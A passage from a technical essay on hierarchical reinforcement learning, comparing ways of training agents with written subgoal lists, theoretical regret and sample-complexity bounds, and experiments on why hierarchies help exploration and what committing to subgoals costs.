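Choosing subgoals at random gives very uneven practice when subgoals have prerequisites. In the key-and-treasure task, suppose each subgoal succeeds half the time and the high-level policy picks at random among unreached subgoals. The agent then makes a proper attempt at Key in half of all episodes, at Door in one out of 8 and at Treasure in one out of 32, so the low level gets 16 times as much practice at Key as at Treasure. Henaff and colleagues raise the same objection to training skills separately, since the agent may need to master other skills to reach the right starting states. If the simulator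 allows it, the designer can start some episodes with the key in hand or the door already open, much as the StarCraft II agent practised building marines with the barracks in place.

Freezing means stopping the low-level policy's learning at some point so that the high-level problem stops changing. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) goes further and uses a low level with no learnable parameters. The paper gives a short proof that the high level's transition probabilities and rewards then stay constant throughout training, since nothing is left that could change them.

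Freezing a policy also makes its faults permanent. Le and colleagues stopped training each subgoal's policy once it had succeeded in more than 90% of its last 100 attempts, which also protected it from the instability of deep Q-learning. If each policy is frozen at a 90% success rate, the value of the plan for the treasure stays at 1.99, compared with 2.35 at 95%. The 90% figure is also somewhat optimistic. A policy with a true success rate of 85% will exceed 90 successes in about 1 in 20 windows of 100 attempts, and because the program checks repeatedly, it may stop training after a lucky run. It would be safer to test the policy on fresh attempts before freezing it.

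Relabelling changes the records instead of the policy. After an attempt, the program replaces the subgoal in the high-level record with whatever the low level actually achieved. If the agent chose Treasure but only picked up the key, the record lists Key as the chosen subgoal. *S3* explains that the high-level policy then learns as though the low level always behaved optimally, so the low level appears not to change.

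Relabelling works best when any state can be a subgoal. With a fixed list, a failed attempt at Door may end in the middle of a corridor, where no subgoal on the list describes what the agent achieved. Relabelling can also hide that a subgoal is out of reach, so HAC, one of the algorithms in the threshold experiments, also tests some subgoals without relabelling them. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) says that using states as subgoals makes training much more stable, but that a low level trained this way has difficulty recognising when it can reuse a behaviour in a different place.

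The method in *S3* gives the high-level policy a bonus for subgoals whose outcomes a learned model can predict. This keeps the high level away from subgoals that the low level cannot yet reach. But in the key-and-treasure task, the bonus would favour Exit, the one subgoal that never fails.

For a short written list, pretraining the low level and then freezing it is probably the best default. It needs no changes to the records, and it makes traces from different points in high-level training easier to compare, because "Key" refers to the same behaviour in all of them. If the low level is still too unreliable for the long plan, the designer can unfreeze it and train both levels together for a while.

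### Letting an expert choose the subgoals

Le and colleagues' hybrid method uses reinforcement learning only at the low level. The high-level policy learns to imitate the subgoal choices of an expert, which can be a human or a program. After each episode, the expert checks whether the agent completed the task. If it failed, the expert labels the correct subgoal for each high-level decision. The algorithm then keeps the low level's experience only up to the agent's first wrong choice of subgoal.

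Suppose the agent fetches the key and then chooses Treasure instead of Door. The low level learns from the walk to the key, but the program discards the fruitless search for the treasure. The label for the start of the episode is Key whether the low level succeeds 50% or 100% of the time, so the high-level target no longer shifts. The drawback is that the label is still Key at a 50% success rate, when Exit is the better choice for the agent. The trace of such an agent mostly reflects the expert's plan, so it is poor evidence of what the agent would have learned to prefer from the task's reward.

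The expert can also correct the low level's individual moves, which takes more effort. Le and colleagues compared this fully supervised version with a flat learner whose expert labels every primitive action in a failed episode. They assumed that labelling a decision and checking whether the agent reached a subgoal each take one unit of effort. For a plan of three subgoals with 20 steps each, labelling the whole episode takes 60 units. With the hierarchy, the expert labels three subgoals, checks three attempts and labels the moves of one failed attempt, for a total of 26. The saving is greatest when both levels have short sequences. If an episode of H steps divides into √H subgoals of √H steps each, the effort falls by a factor of roughly √H. These figures compare upper bounds under idealised assumptions, and they leave out the check at the end of every episode, which both methods need.

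Le and colleagues first experimented with mazes of 16 rooms with lava between them. The agent had five subgoals: go to the next room north, south, east or west, or go to the target. A typical route needed 10 to 12 subgoals of about five steps each. With an expert at both levels, the agent's success rate on new mazes approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 episodes. h-DQN never earned a reward. Even when the researchers gave it the first half of each route, its success rate levelled off at about 30%. Its high-level policy learned only from reward, which made it too hard to choose correctly 10 times in a row from four or five subgoals.

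The second experiment returned to the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with four subgoals: the bottom of the right-hand stairs, the key, the stairs again and the door. The episode ended at the agent's first death so that the agent could not take the key and then die on purpose to skip the journey back. In 100 runs of the hybrid method, each limited to 4 million frames, 89 agents learned the first two subgoals and 81 the first three. Almost half had not mastered the door by the end. Each subgoal had its own network, because a shared one got worse at old subgoals as it learned new ones.

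Le and colleagues also ran h-DQN with only the first two subgoals, and none of the runs mastered getting the key. They attribute this to bad choices by the high level, which filled the low level's memories with useless experience. The failure is hard to reconcile with the 400 points that Kulkarni and colleagues reported for h-DQN. The two experiments used different subgoals, networks and rules about lives, any of which may have affected the results. At the least, h-DQN's success was sensitive to details of the set-up.

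This room required little human effort because the order of the four subgoals never changes. The expert had to write it down only once, and a program could then produce the labels. But if a designer already knows the right order in every situation, the high-level policy has little left to learn. The method is more useful in the mazes, where the correct sequence is different every time.

### Training both levels on billions of steps

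Until recently, hierarchical agents trained on millions of steps while flat agents routinely trained on billions, partly because hierarchical training was slow. Different copies of the environment may be running different options with different rewards, which makes them hard to process together on a graphics processor. Henaff and colleagues solved this in Scalable Option Learning (SOL) by using a single network for every policy. An extra input sets whether the network acts as the high-level policy or as a particular option. SOL processed 43,000 steps per second, compared with 55 to 1,200 for four earlier hierarchical systems and 50,000 for a flat agent. SOL's longest experiment ran for 30 billion steps and took two weeks. At 55 steps per second, it would have taken about 17 years.

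SOL's options come from a short list that people wrote. Each option has a reward function but, unlike the subgoals discussed so far, no completion test. For the dungeon game *NetHack*, the list contained Score, whose reward is the change in the game score, and Health, whose reward is the change in the character's health. The high-level policy picks an option and a duration, which must be a power of two, such as 16 or 32 steps. A trace would therefore show that the agent ran Health for 64 steps, but not whether it had achieved anything by the end.

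Both levels train together from the start, without pretraining or freezing either one. When the high-level policy switches from Score to Health, the update for Score adds Score's estimate of the reward it would have collected by continuing. What the agent does under Health therefore doesn't affect the value of Score. The high-level policy's learning problem still changes as the options improve, but SOL learns from a steady supply of recent experience instead of a large store of old data.

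One of the test environments, TreasureDash, closely resembles the key-and-treasure task. The agent has 40 steps in a hallway. Taking the stairs earns 20 points and ends the episode, and each piece of gold earns 1. The best plan is to spend 16 steps collecting eight pieces of gold and the other 24 walking back to the stairs, for 28 points. SOL came close to 28, and its high-level policy learned to run the gold option for exactly 16 steps. The other agents scored only 20 to 23 points, even with more training.

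Two of these comparisons help separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the extra rewards. SOL outperformed both a flat agent that received the option rewards on top of the task reward and a hierarchical agent in which both levels learned from the task reward alone. It also outscored both in *NetHack*, where it was still improving after 30 billion steps. In these tasks, the agent needed two levels and a separate, useful reward for the lower one.

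Flat agents solved all the standard point-maze environments after enough training, so Henaff and colleagues had to design a harder maze to find a difference between methods. In that maze, the agent starts near the goal but behind a wall, so it has to move away from the goal before it can approach it. SOL succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other methods never did.

Henaff and colleagues also varied the list of options. Adding duplicates of useful options made little difference. Adding two useless options slowed learning, but the agent eventually caught up. An agent with billions of training steps can learn to ignore a bad entry, unlike h-DQN in the two-key maze.

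## How subgoals shorten the episode and what that gains

The effective episode length is the number of high-level decisions in an episode. In the key-and-treasure task, the long plan takes 60 time steps but only three high-level decisions. The ratio can be much larger in other tasks. When OpenAI introduced MLSH, an algorithm that learns its own low-level policies, it gave the example of a solution that takes 2,000 primitive actions but only 10 high-level actions.

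With subgoals, the high-level policy has fewer choices to get right, and the reward has fewer choices to propagate back through. The treasure's value is still discounted by γ⁶⁰.

### Three decisions instead of 60

Suppose all value estimates start at zero and the agent keeps repeating the long plan. Each Q-learning update carries information back by one decision. The first episode changes only the estimate for Treasure, the second also changes the one for Door, and the third also changes the one for Key. A flat agent that repeats the same 60 moves doesn't change the estimate for its first move until the 60th episode. With a learning rate of 0.1, the high-level policy's estimate for its first choice gets halfway to its final value after 27 episodes, while the flat agent's takes about 600.

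In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) prove a general version of this for deterministic tasks with a single goal. If the learner updates every state in each sweep, the number of sweeps it needs grows in proportion to (L + log(1/ε))/α, where L is the number of decisions between the state and the goal, ε is the acceptable error, and α is the learning rate.

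A flat agent can close much of this gap without subgoals by using multi-step returns. Each update adds the rewards from the next n steps to the estimated value of the state reached after them. At n = 20, information travels back 60 steps in three updates.

Shortening the episode also makes search easier. If the agent picks at random and all four subgoals are always available, it chooses Key, Door and Treasure in three consecutive choices with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The actual task removes subgoals once they are reached, which raises the chance to 1 in 24, and allows wasted attempts along the way, which raises it to the 1 in 8 calculated earlier. A flat agent picking at random from four primitive actions produces one particular 60-step sequence with probability (1/4)⁶⁰, or about 7.5 in 10³⁷.

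That last comparison overstates the hierarchy's advantage, because many different sequences reach the treasure. If the key is 10 squares to the right and 10 squares up in an open room, there are 184,756 shortest routes to it. With similarly open routes to the door and the treasure, the building would have about 6 × 10¹⁵ shortest plans, and the chance of hitting one would be about 5 in 10²¹. Routes with detours add more solutions. Li and colleagues' measure of exploration difficulty, described below, sums over every solution for this reason. Even with all these solutions, the flat agent's search is still hopeless.

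### The work that moves to the lower level

The 1-in-64 figure also depends on the low-level policy already being able to fetch keys and open doors, which it can't do at the start of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a hierarchy "does not remove the low-level control problem". The agent still has to learn skills that take 20, 15 and 25 steps.

Splitting the problem still helps because the attempts needed for the three skills are added together instead of multiplied. Finding one particular sequence for each skill takes about 4²⁰ + 4¹⁵ + 4²⁵ attempts, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Finding one particular 60-step sequence takes 4⁶⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁶. Both figures are far too high, for the reason just given. The gap between them comes from the low-level rewards for reaching Key and Door. A flat agent that earned a bonus the first time it picked up the key and the first time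 it opened the door would face the same three searches. The 25-step skill accounts for 99.9% of the first total, so a list with one very long subgoal loses most of the benefit.

The rest of the saving depends on reusing the skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning the three skills takes 3,000 episodes, and that the agent then needs 100 episodes to master each new building, while a flat agent needs 1,000. After three buildings the hierarchical agent has used more episodes in total (3,300 against 3,000), but after four it has used fewer (3,400 against 4,000). For agents that have to discover their own hierarchy, Klissarov and colleagues treat the central question as over what horizon the benefits outweigh the effort of discovery and learning. With a written list of subgoals, the designer does the discovery, but the agent still has to learn the skills.

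### When a hierarchy provably learns faster

Theorists measure the speed of learning mainly by regret and sample complexity. Regret is the total reward an agent loses during training compared with following the best policy from the first episode. Sample complexity is the number of episodes an agent needs before its policy is, with high probability, within some small amount ε of the best. The formulas below leave out logarithmic factors and constants. In them, S is the number of states, A is the number of primitive actions, H is the maximum number of time steps in an episode and N is the number of episodes.

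The effective episode length appears directly in the regret bound of Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*. If the agent has O options whose low-level policies are already fixed, its regret grows no faster than

H √(S O d N)

where d is the average number of high-level decisions per episode. For the flat version of the same algorithm, the bound is H √(S A H N). In the key-and-treasure task O and A are both 4, so with d = 3 and H = 60 the hierarchical bound is smaller by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The agent would reach the same average loss per episode in one-twentieth of the episodes.

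The advantage nearly disappears if the agent has to learn the options as well. Drappo and colleagues alternate between the levels, freezing one while the other learns and doubling the length of each phase. This adds a second term to the bound, and the whole becomes

C₁ H √(S O d N) + C₂ D √(O S A D N)

where D is the longest that an option can last, and C₁ and C₂ are coefficients that allow for differences between the states that different policies visit. With both coefficients at 1 and D = 25, the bound for the key-and-treasure task is only 1.3 times smaller than the flat one.

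These ratios indicate how difficulty scales and are not forecasts. If the building has 100 squares, the task has 300 states, because each square can occur with no key, with the key, or with the door open. The simple formula for fixed options then applies only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes, because another term in the bound dominates until then.

A limited list of subgoals adds a loss that more training can't remove. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) restates a result from Fruit and Lazaric (2017) that an agent's regret equals its regret within the high-level problem plus the length of training times the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy the options allow. For the list without Door, that gap is 2.74 − 0.90 = 1.84 per episode.

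#### Repeated subproblems

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on the value of reuse. They divide the states into blocks, such as the rooms of a building, and call two blocks equivalent if they have the same layout, rewards and effects of actions. M is the number of states in the largest block, including the exits just outside it, and K is the number of different kinds of block. If the agent plans perfectly with what it knows, the regret bound is

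H^(3/2) M √K √(A N)

instead of H^(3/2) S √(A N) for an agent that doesn't know about the blocks. The whole improvement is the replacement of S by M√K.

In a maze of 100 identical rooms, each with 25 squares and four exits, S is 2,500, M is 29 and K is 1, so the bound is 86 times smaller. If all 100 rooms are different, K is 100 and M√K is 290, still 8.6 times smaller than S. Repetition therefore accounts for a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of 8.6 comes from knowing that a move cannot take the agent beyond the current room and its exits.

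Wen and colleagues assume that the agent starts with the correct division into blocks and knows which blocks are equivalent. The algorithm they analyse samples a plausible model of the environment before each episode and plans with it, whereas h-DQN uses deep Q-learning. Their theorem is also of little use for the key-and-treasure task, where the agent needs each skill once per episode. It would apply to a building with 10 locked doors that all open in the same way.

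#### Dividing the task between two levels

Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn both levels together from a given set of subgoals. They derive a lower bound, the number of episodes that any algorithm must use on the hardest problem of a given size. For flat agents, an earlier result puts this at S A H²/ε². For a hierarchical agent with G subgoals, it is

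max( Sₗ G A Hₗ² , Sₕ G Hₕ² ) / ε²

where Sₗ and Hₗ are the number of states and the maximum number of steps for the low-level policy, Sₕ and Hₕ are the same quantities for the high-level policy, and H = Hₗ × Hₕ. Only the harder of the two levels counts, so a good hierarchy divides the difficulty evenly. A short list helps both levels, because G appears in both terms. The low level benefits most when it can ignore much of the state. In the maze, it can treat the same square in every room as one state.

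In the maze of 100 rooms, if crossing a room takes up to 10 steps and a route passes through up to 20 rooms, the flat expression is 2,500 times the hierarchical one. For the key-and-treasure task, take Hₗ = 25, Hₕ = 3 and H = 75. If the low level needs to know only which of 100 squares the agent is on, the low-level term is 1,000,000 and the high-level term is 108, compared with 6,750,000 for a flat agent. The hierarchy gains a factor of about 7. Nearly all the remaining difficulty is in learning the skills, so cutting the high-level sequence from three decisions to two would make almost no difference.

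Robert and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes of 4 to 1,024 rooms. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a hierarchical version whose high level learns only from attempts that reached their subgoal. When all the rooms were identical, the hierarchy made little difference in mazes of 4 or 16 rooms but a large difference in bigger ones. With four different room layouts, the low level had more to learn, so the maze had to be larger before the hierarchy helped.

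A ratio of two lower bounds doesn't guarantee that any algorithm achieves the saving. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that is proven to need at most about Sₗ A Hₗ² Hₕ²/ε² episodes in tasks with a goal and sparse rewards. This bound is smaller than the one for its flat counterpart by a factor of Sₕ, the number of high-level states, which is 100 in the maze.

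The proof needs two conditions to limit how much the high-level problem shifts. One is that a nearly optimal low-level policy must end up in nearly the same places as the optimal one. The subgoal Key satisfies this if the agent always picks up the key on the same square. "Be in the next room" might not, since two equally good policies could leave by different doors, and the high-level policy would then face a different problem in each case.

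The two results are hard to reconcile. Robert and colleagues' lower bound grows with the number of high-level states and subgoals, but Jonsson and colleagues' upper bound depends on neither, so with enough rooms the upper bound falls below the lower one. This is probably partly because Jonsson and colleagues' agent knows in advance how the high-level state changes, for example that the top door of room 3 leads to room 1. Both papers support the safer conclusion that large tasks with small, reusable parts gain the most.

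#### Sparse rewards and compressible solutions

Li and colleagues ask which tasks suit skills in the first place. They restrict themselves to deterministic tasks with a single rewarded goal and use two measures:

learning difficulty = A × average of L(s)

exploration difficulty = average of −log q(s)

Adding subgoals to the primitive actions shortens solutions but gives the agent more choices at each decision. In the key-and-treasure task, the shortest solution from the start takes 60 decisions with the four primitive actions alone and 3 when four subgoals are added. The learning difficulty, calculated here as the number of available choices times the number of decisions in the shortest solution, therefore falls from 4 × 60 = 240 to 8 × 3 = 24. With only the subgoals, it would be 4 × 3 = 12.

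Their main theorem limits how far skills can reduce learning difficulty:

new difficulty / old difficulty ≥ (A₊ log A₀) / (A₀ log A₊) × I

A₀ is the number of primitive actions, A₊ is the number of choices after the skills are added, and I measures how incompressible the solutions are. I is near 0 if solutions from different states have a lot in common and near 1 if they look like unrelated random sequences. Going from four choices to eight makes the first factor 4/3, so if I is above 0.75, skills cannot reduce learning difficulty.

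The kind of skill affects I. A macroaction is a fixed sequence of moves, such as "left, left, up", so solutions that differ in their moves still differ when written with macroactions. The subgoal Key is more expressive because the low-level policy can take a different route from every square, and all those routes count as one choice at the upper level.

In experiments with automatically discovered skills, the hierarchy saved a smaller share of experience on tasks with higher incompressibility, as the theory predicts. The hierarchical agent needed 0.0007% as much experience as a flat agent in a simple cliff-walking grid (incompressibility 0), 0.023% in a grid where the agent visits objects in order (0.15), 64% in the 8-puzzle (0.52), and 73% on a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube (0.81).

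The corresponding bound for exploration does not get worse as the list gets longer. Li and colleagues conclude that skills help exploration more than they help learning from experience already collected, and they prove that in some environments skills improve exploration but make this learning worse.

The measures leave out how hard the skills are to learn. A single skill that solves the task from any state would reduce learning difficulty to A₀ + 1, or 5 in the key-and-treasure task, which is lower than any list of subgoals achieves, but learning that skill is the original problem. The measures are therefore useful for comparing lists whose skills are about equally hard to learn.

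### Separating the claimed benefits

The theory suggests that a hierarchy helps mainly with exploration. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, which tested four claims about agents whose high-level actions each last several steps and have a meaning, such as "go to that spot".

| Claimed benefit | How it would work | Finding |
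|---|---|---|
| Longer training transitions | One update covers several time steps | Helps, but a flat agent gets the same gain from multi-step returns |
| Longer exploration | The agent keeps to one behaviour for several steps | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| Training on meaningful actions | The value of "go there" is easier to learn than the value of a joint movement | Negligible |
| Exploring with meaningful actions | The agent tries random destinations instead of random joint movements | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |

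The four tasks used a simulated four-legged robot. In AntMaze, it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, it first has to push a block out of the way, and in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze it pushes a small block to a target. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress, even with multi-step returns.

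Most of the experiments used HIRO, a hierarchical method whose high-level policy normally generates a new target position every 10 steps. Nachum and colleagues first separated two uses of that number: the length of the transitions from which the high level learns, and how long the agent keeps a target while it collects experience. Training on transitions longer than one step was crucial in AntMaze and AntPush, but lengthening them beyond that showed no clear further benefit. Keeping a target for longer during exploration tended to help in every task except AntMaze. Even an agent that picked a new target at every step did noticeably better than a flat one, so duration could not fully explain the advantage of hierarchy.

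A flat "shadow" agent then trained alongside HIRO, drawing 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's, so that it no longer depended on its own exploration. If high-level actions made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind. With three-step returns, the best setting, it performed about as well as HIRO in every task except AntMaze, where it was slightly worse.

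The last experiment removed the hierarchy but kept its style of exploration. Explore & Exploit has two flat policies, one trained to earn the task's reward and one to reach randomly drawn positions. At regular intervals the program chooses which one acts, picking the reward policy with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Switching Ensemble has five flat policies, all trained on the task's reward, and picks one at random at each interval. Both roughly matched HIRO, except that Explore & Exploit fell short in AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble in AntPush. Switching less often than every step almost always helped. An agent that moves at random on a grid keeps doubling back, so after n steps it is typically only about √n squares from where it started, and it needs around 400 steps to get 20 squares away. Sticking to one behaviour for several steps avoids much of this.

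The experiments covered four related tasks with one kind of robot, and the high-level actions all had a fixed duration. They didn't test whether skills learned on one task help with the next, which accounts for much of the gain according to the theory. The design is convincing within those limits, because the shadow agent and the two exploration methods are opposite tests that support the same conclusion.

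### What later experiments add

Offline reinforcement learning can test whether hierarchies help only with exploration, because the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and never explores. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchies do very well in this setting. In a large ant maze, the hierarchical method HIQL succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat policy that learned its values similarly. HIQL also trains its values without multi-step returns, so neither of the benefits that Nachum and colleagues confirmed can explain the difference.

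Zhou and Kao trace it to how the policies learn from those values. With a distant goal, one step left or right changes the estimated value so little that errors in the estimate hide the difference, whereas the effect on a nearby subgoal is easy to see. A flat policy trained to judge its actions by progress towards a nearby subgoal reached 55%. They attribute the remaining gap to the data, since recorded actions are more often good for reaching a place 20 steps ahead than one 500 steps ahead. They then built both advantages into the training of a single flat policy, which needed no subgoals once trained and matched or beat the best existing methods across 20 datasets.

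Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot tasks. Standard flat methods levelled off far below full success, and a network 35 times larger didn't solve the problem. Park and colleagues distinguish two problems that long tasks cause: errors in value estimates build up as each estimate learns from the next, and the right action depends on the goal in a more complicated way as the goal gets further away.

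They isolated the first effect in a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the chain grew from 256 to 4,096 states, an agent that learned from single steps got worse faster than one that used 64-step returns, and its value estimates had much larger errors. On the robot tasks, multi-step returns alone helped in some cases and a two-level policy alone helped in others. Flat policies never succeeded on the hardest task, moving eight cubes. Only methods that shortened both horizons made real progress on all four tasks, though none mastered all four.

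These results support the finding about multi-step returns but contradict the idea that having two levels makes no difference to learning itself. The older tasks may have been too short to reveal a difference. But shortening the horizon can discard information the agent needs to identify the best policy, as *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows.

Subgoals also help with more than exploration when agents collect their own data. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to predict the actions of agents that visit coloured locations in a set order. New tasks required longer sequences in new orders and gave one reward at the end. Sampling actions one at a time from the trained network solved these tasks about once in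 a million attempts, too rarely for reinforcement learning to get started. A second network learned to steer the first with internal signals, each of which corresponds to a subgoal such as "go to blue" and stays on until the agent gets there. Reinforcement learning over these signals reached a high success rate.

In one variant, the agent had to choose a new signal at every time step. It began with a high success rate but failed to improve within a million episodes. Since it was already finding rewards, exploration can't explain the failure. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute it to credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions led to the reward. Their method adjusts every decision in an episode according to the final result, which makes learning noisier when there are more decisions. Nachum and colleagues' agents learned value estimates step by step, which may be why multi-step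 returns were a good enough substitute in their case.

### From generated subgoals to a written list

Nachum and colleagues' results come mostly from agents that generate target positions as subgoals. They also tested an agent that chooses from a fixed set of five options, but these had no assigned meaning, and none corresponds to Key or Door. All five options learned from the task's reward, and the high-level policy chose which one to run.

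The finding about exploration probably applies even more strongly to a fixed set of subgoals, because every subgoal on a good list is worth trying somewhere, while a random position may be useless or out of reach. This advantage comes from the designer's knowledge as much as from the two-level hierarchy, so a fair comparison should give a flat agent the same knowledge. SOL, the *NetHack* agent, still performed better in such a comparison, so being able to switch between separate policies helped there beyond the benefit of the extra rewards.

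The finding that multi-step returns can replace long training transitions is less likely to apply here. HIRO's targets lasted 10 steps, and three-step returns worked best for the shadow agent. The Key subgoal lasts 20 steps and the Treasure subgoal lasts 25. A return over that many steps includes any exploratory detours the agent made, so it can be a very poor estimate of the first action's value. The high-level policy has a related problem with old data, but it needs only three good estimates.

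A designer can repeat the shadow experiment with any written list of subgoals by training the two-level agent and a flat agent that uses multi-step returns and learns partly from the two-level agent's experience. If the flat agent finds the treasure as reliably as the two-level agent, the list mainly helped with exploration, and the designer could drop the hierarchy after training unless people want to read its traces. If the flat agent still fails with good experience in its memory, the shorter decision sequence is also helping the two-level agent learn.

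## What committing to a subgoal costs

An agent that picks subgoals from a list and completes each one before picking the next can lose reward in three ways. The list may make the best behaviour impossible. The subgoals may lead the agent away from a reward it has not found yet. And the agent may keep pursuing one subgoal after events have made another one better.

### The best plan that the hierarchy allows

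A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that follows the hierarchy earns more. For example, if the key-and-treasure list lacks Door, a policy that heads straight for Exit is hierarchically optimal, even though it earns 0.90 instead of 2.74.

Dietterich designed MAXQ to reach a weaker standard, recursive optimality. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. This standard leaves out how the state where one subtask ends affects the next subtask.

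Suppose the building has a second key, and either key satisfies the Key subgoal. The first key is still 20 steps from the start, and opening the door from there takes 15 more. The second is 22 steps from the start, but opening the door from there takes only 5 more. The low-level policy's own reward is worth 0.82 for the nearer key and 0.80 for the farther one, so it learns to fetch the nearer key. The agent then reaches the treasure at step 60, and the whole plan is worth 2.74. With the farther key, it would reach the treasure at step 52, and the plan would be worth 2.96.

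The agent that fetches the nearer key is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Its high-level policy can't correct the mistake because the subgoal list has only one entry for both keys.

Dietterich accepted the weaker standard because it lets an agent learn each subtask without accounting for the context in which it will be used. For example, an agent that learns to fetch a key without considering the door can use the same skill in a building with no door.

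One way to recover the better plan is to give the low-level policy an exit reward, which Liu and Jing describe as usual for options but not for goal-conditioned agents. When the option ends, the low-level policy receives the high-level policy's value for the state in which it stopped. It would then fetch the farther key, because 0.99²² × 3.70 is greater than 0.99²⁰ × 3.34. However, this ties the skill to one task, and the low-level policy's objective changes whenever the high-level estimates do.

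The other way is to put the missing information into the subgoal. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which uses MAXQ in one of its applications, notes that a designer can enable hierarchical optimality selectively by giving a subtask the relevant state features as parameters. Here the parameter would be the key's location, and the high-level policy could choose the key by the door as its subgoal. This works better for a written list of subgoals because the skill stays reusable and the trace records which key the agent went for.

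Freezing the low-level policy doesn't help. Dietterich cites a proof that learning over a fixed set of options converges to a hierarchically optimal solution, but that solution is optimal only for the behaviour those options already have. If the frozen policy fetches the nearer key, the best plan the high-level policy can find is worth 2.74.

### When subgoals get in the way of exploration

Subgoals often help an agent explore, but they can also hinder it. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) showed this in a grid of four rooms with 104 states. The agent starts at a random place in the upper left room and earns a reward of 1 at a goal near the lower right corner. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise.

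The agents learned by Q-learning and chose at random one time in ten. Some had four options, one for each doorway between rooms, in addition to the four primitive actions. An agent could interrupt an option if it reached a state where another choice had a higher estimated value. Each learning curve is an average of 50 runs.

The main comparison used doorway options that already worked perfectly. An agent that could use them everywhere from the first episode learned more slowly than plain Q-learning, which had no options. A second agent, which received the options only after 20 episodes, matched plain Q-learning until then and quickly improved to the best policy afterwards. A third had the options from the start but could not use them in the room with the goal, and it also learned faster than plain Q-learning.

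The slow agent had trouble because all its estimates started at zero, so it chose at random until it first found the goal. Each option it picked took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal, and from there it needed at least five primitive moves in a row to reach the goal. It chose among four primitive actions and three options at a doorway, and among four of each elsewhere. Starting from a doorway, it would therefore make five primitive moves in a row only about one time in 28, and most such runs would not end at the goal.

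A similar problem would arise in the key-and-treasure task if the designer left Treasure off the list and relied on primitive actions for the last stretch. Once the door is open, an agent acting at random chooses among four primitive actions and Exit. The chance that it avoids Exit for the 25 steps it needs is 0.8²⁵, or about 1 in 265, even before counting moves in the wrong direction.

Jong and colleagues tried to solve this with better exploration. They used optimistic starting values, a standard method in which every estimate begins at its highest possible value. Results that fall short lower an estimate, so the agent keeps turning to choices it has tried less. This stopped the wandering, but it also removed any benefit from the options. A plain Q-learning agent, an agent that learned its doorway options along the way and an agent with perfect options all learned at the same speed, even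 though the last also had an option that went straight to the goal.

An optimistic agent settles on an option only after it has learned that no other choice is better. So it has to try the poor primitive actions in every state enough times to rule them out, just as it would without options.

Taking primitive actions away did work. One agent could use only doorway options in every room but the last, where it could use only primitive actions. It learned about as fast as the agent whose options were barred from the goal room. An option could leave it in one of only four states, and a primitive action in one of only 24, so it had far fewer than the full 104 states to explore. When Jong and colleagues also let it use options in the last room, the old problem returned.

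In another experiment, an agent learned its option policies while it learned the task and did much worse than plain Q-learning. Jong and colleagues attribute this to the same poor exploration, not to the changing options. In a further experiment, an agent used ordinary Q-learning for 20 episodes and then built options by replaying its stored experience. It improved sharply, but so did an agent that created no options and used the same number of replay updates on its ordinary value estimates. Some earlier work that credited options with faster learning may therefore have measured the effect of replay.

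These results come from one small grid with a single goal, and two of the successful agents depended on someone knowing which room held the goal. If the designer has that kind of knowledge, the results favour restrictive initiation sets and a list without primitive actions wherever the subgoals cover the task. Otherwise, the designer can add the options late, but then they can't help the agent find its first reward.

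### When events overtake a subgoal

Suppose the agent is five steps into its walk to the key when the locked door opens by itself. The treasure is now 35 steps away. If the agent turns round at once, it gets the treasure at step 40, for a value of 3.34. Under call-and-return, it first fetches a key it no longer needs and gets the treasure at step 60, for a value of 2.74.

In their October 2026 analysis, Liu and Jing split the loss from committing to a subgoal into two parts. Execution suboptimality is the reward an agent loses by running its trained policies call-and-return instead of choosing a subgoal again at every step. Policy suboptimality is the further loss from training the high-level policy as though every subgoal would run to its end.

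One example is a corridor that runs around a solid block. The agent starts near the lower right corner, and the goal is the upper left corner. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the return is minus the number of steps. The goal is 12 steps away going left and 14 going right. At each decision, the high-level policy chooses between two subgoals, the squares exactly five steps away in each direction.

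Two corners each have a 50% chance of moving the agent when it steps onto them. The lower left corner moves it two squares up towards the goal. The lower right corner, which is next to the start, moves it up to the upper right corner, five steps from the goal.

| High-level policy optimal for | Run call-and-return | Choosing again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

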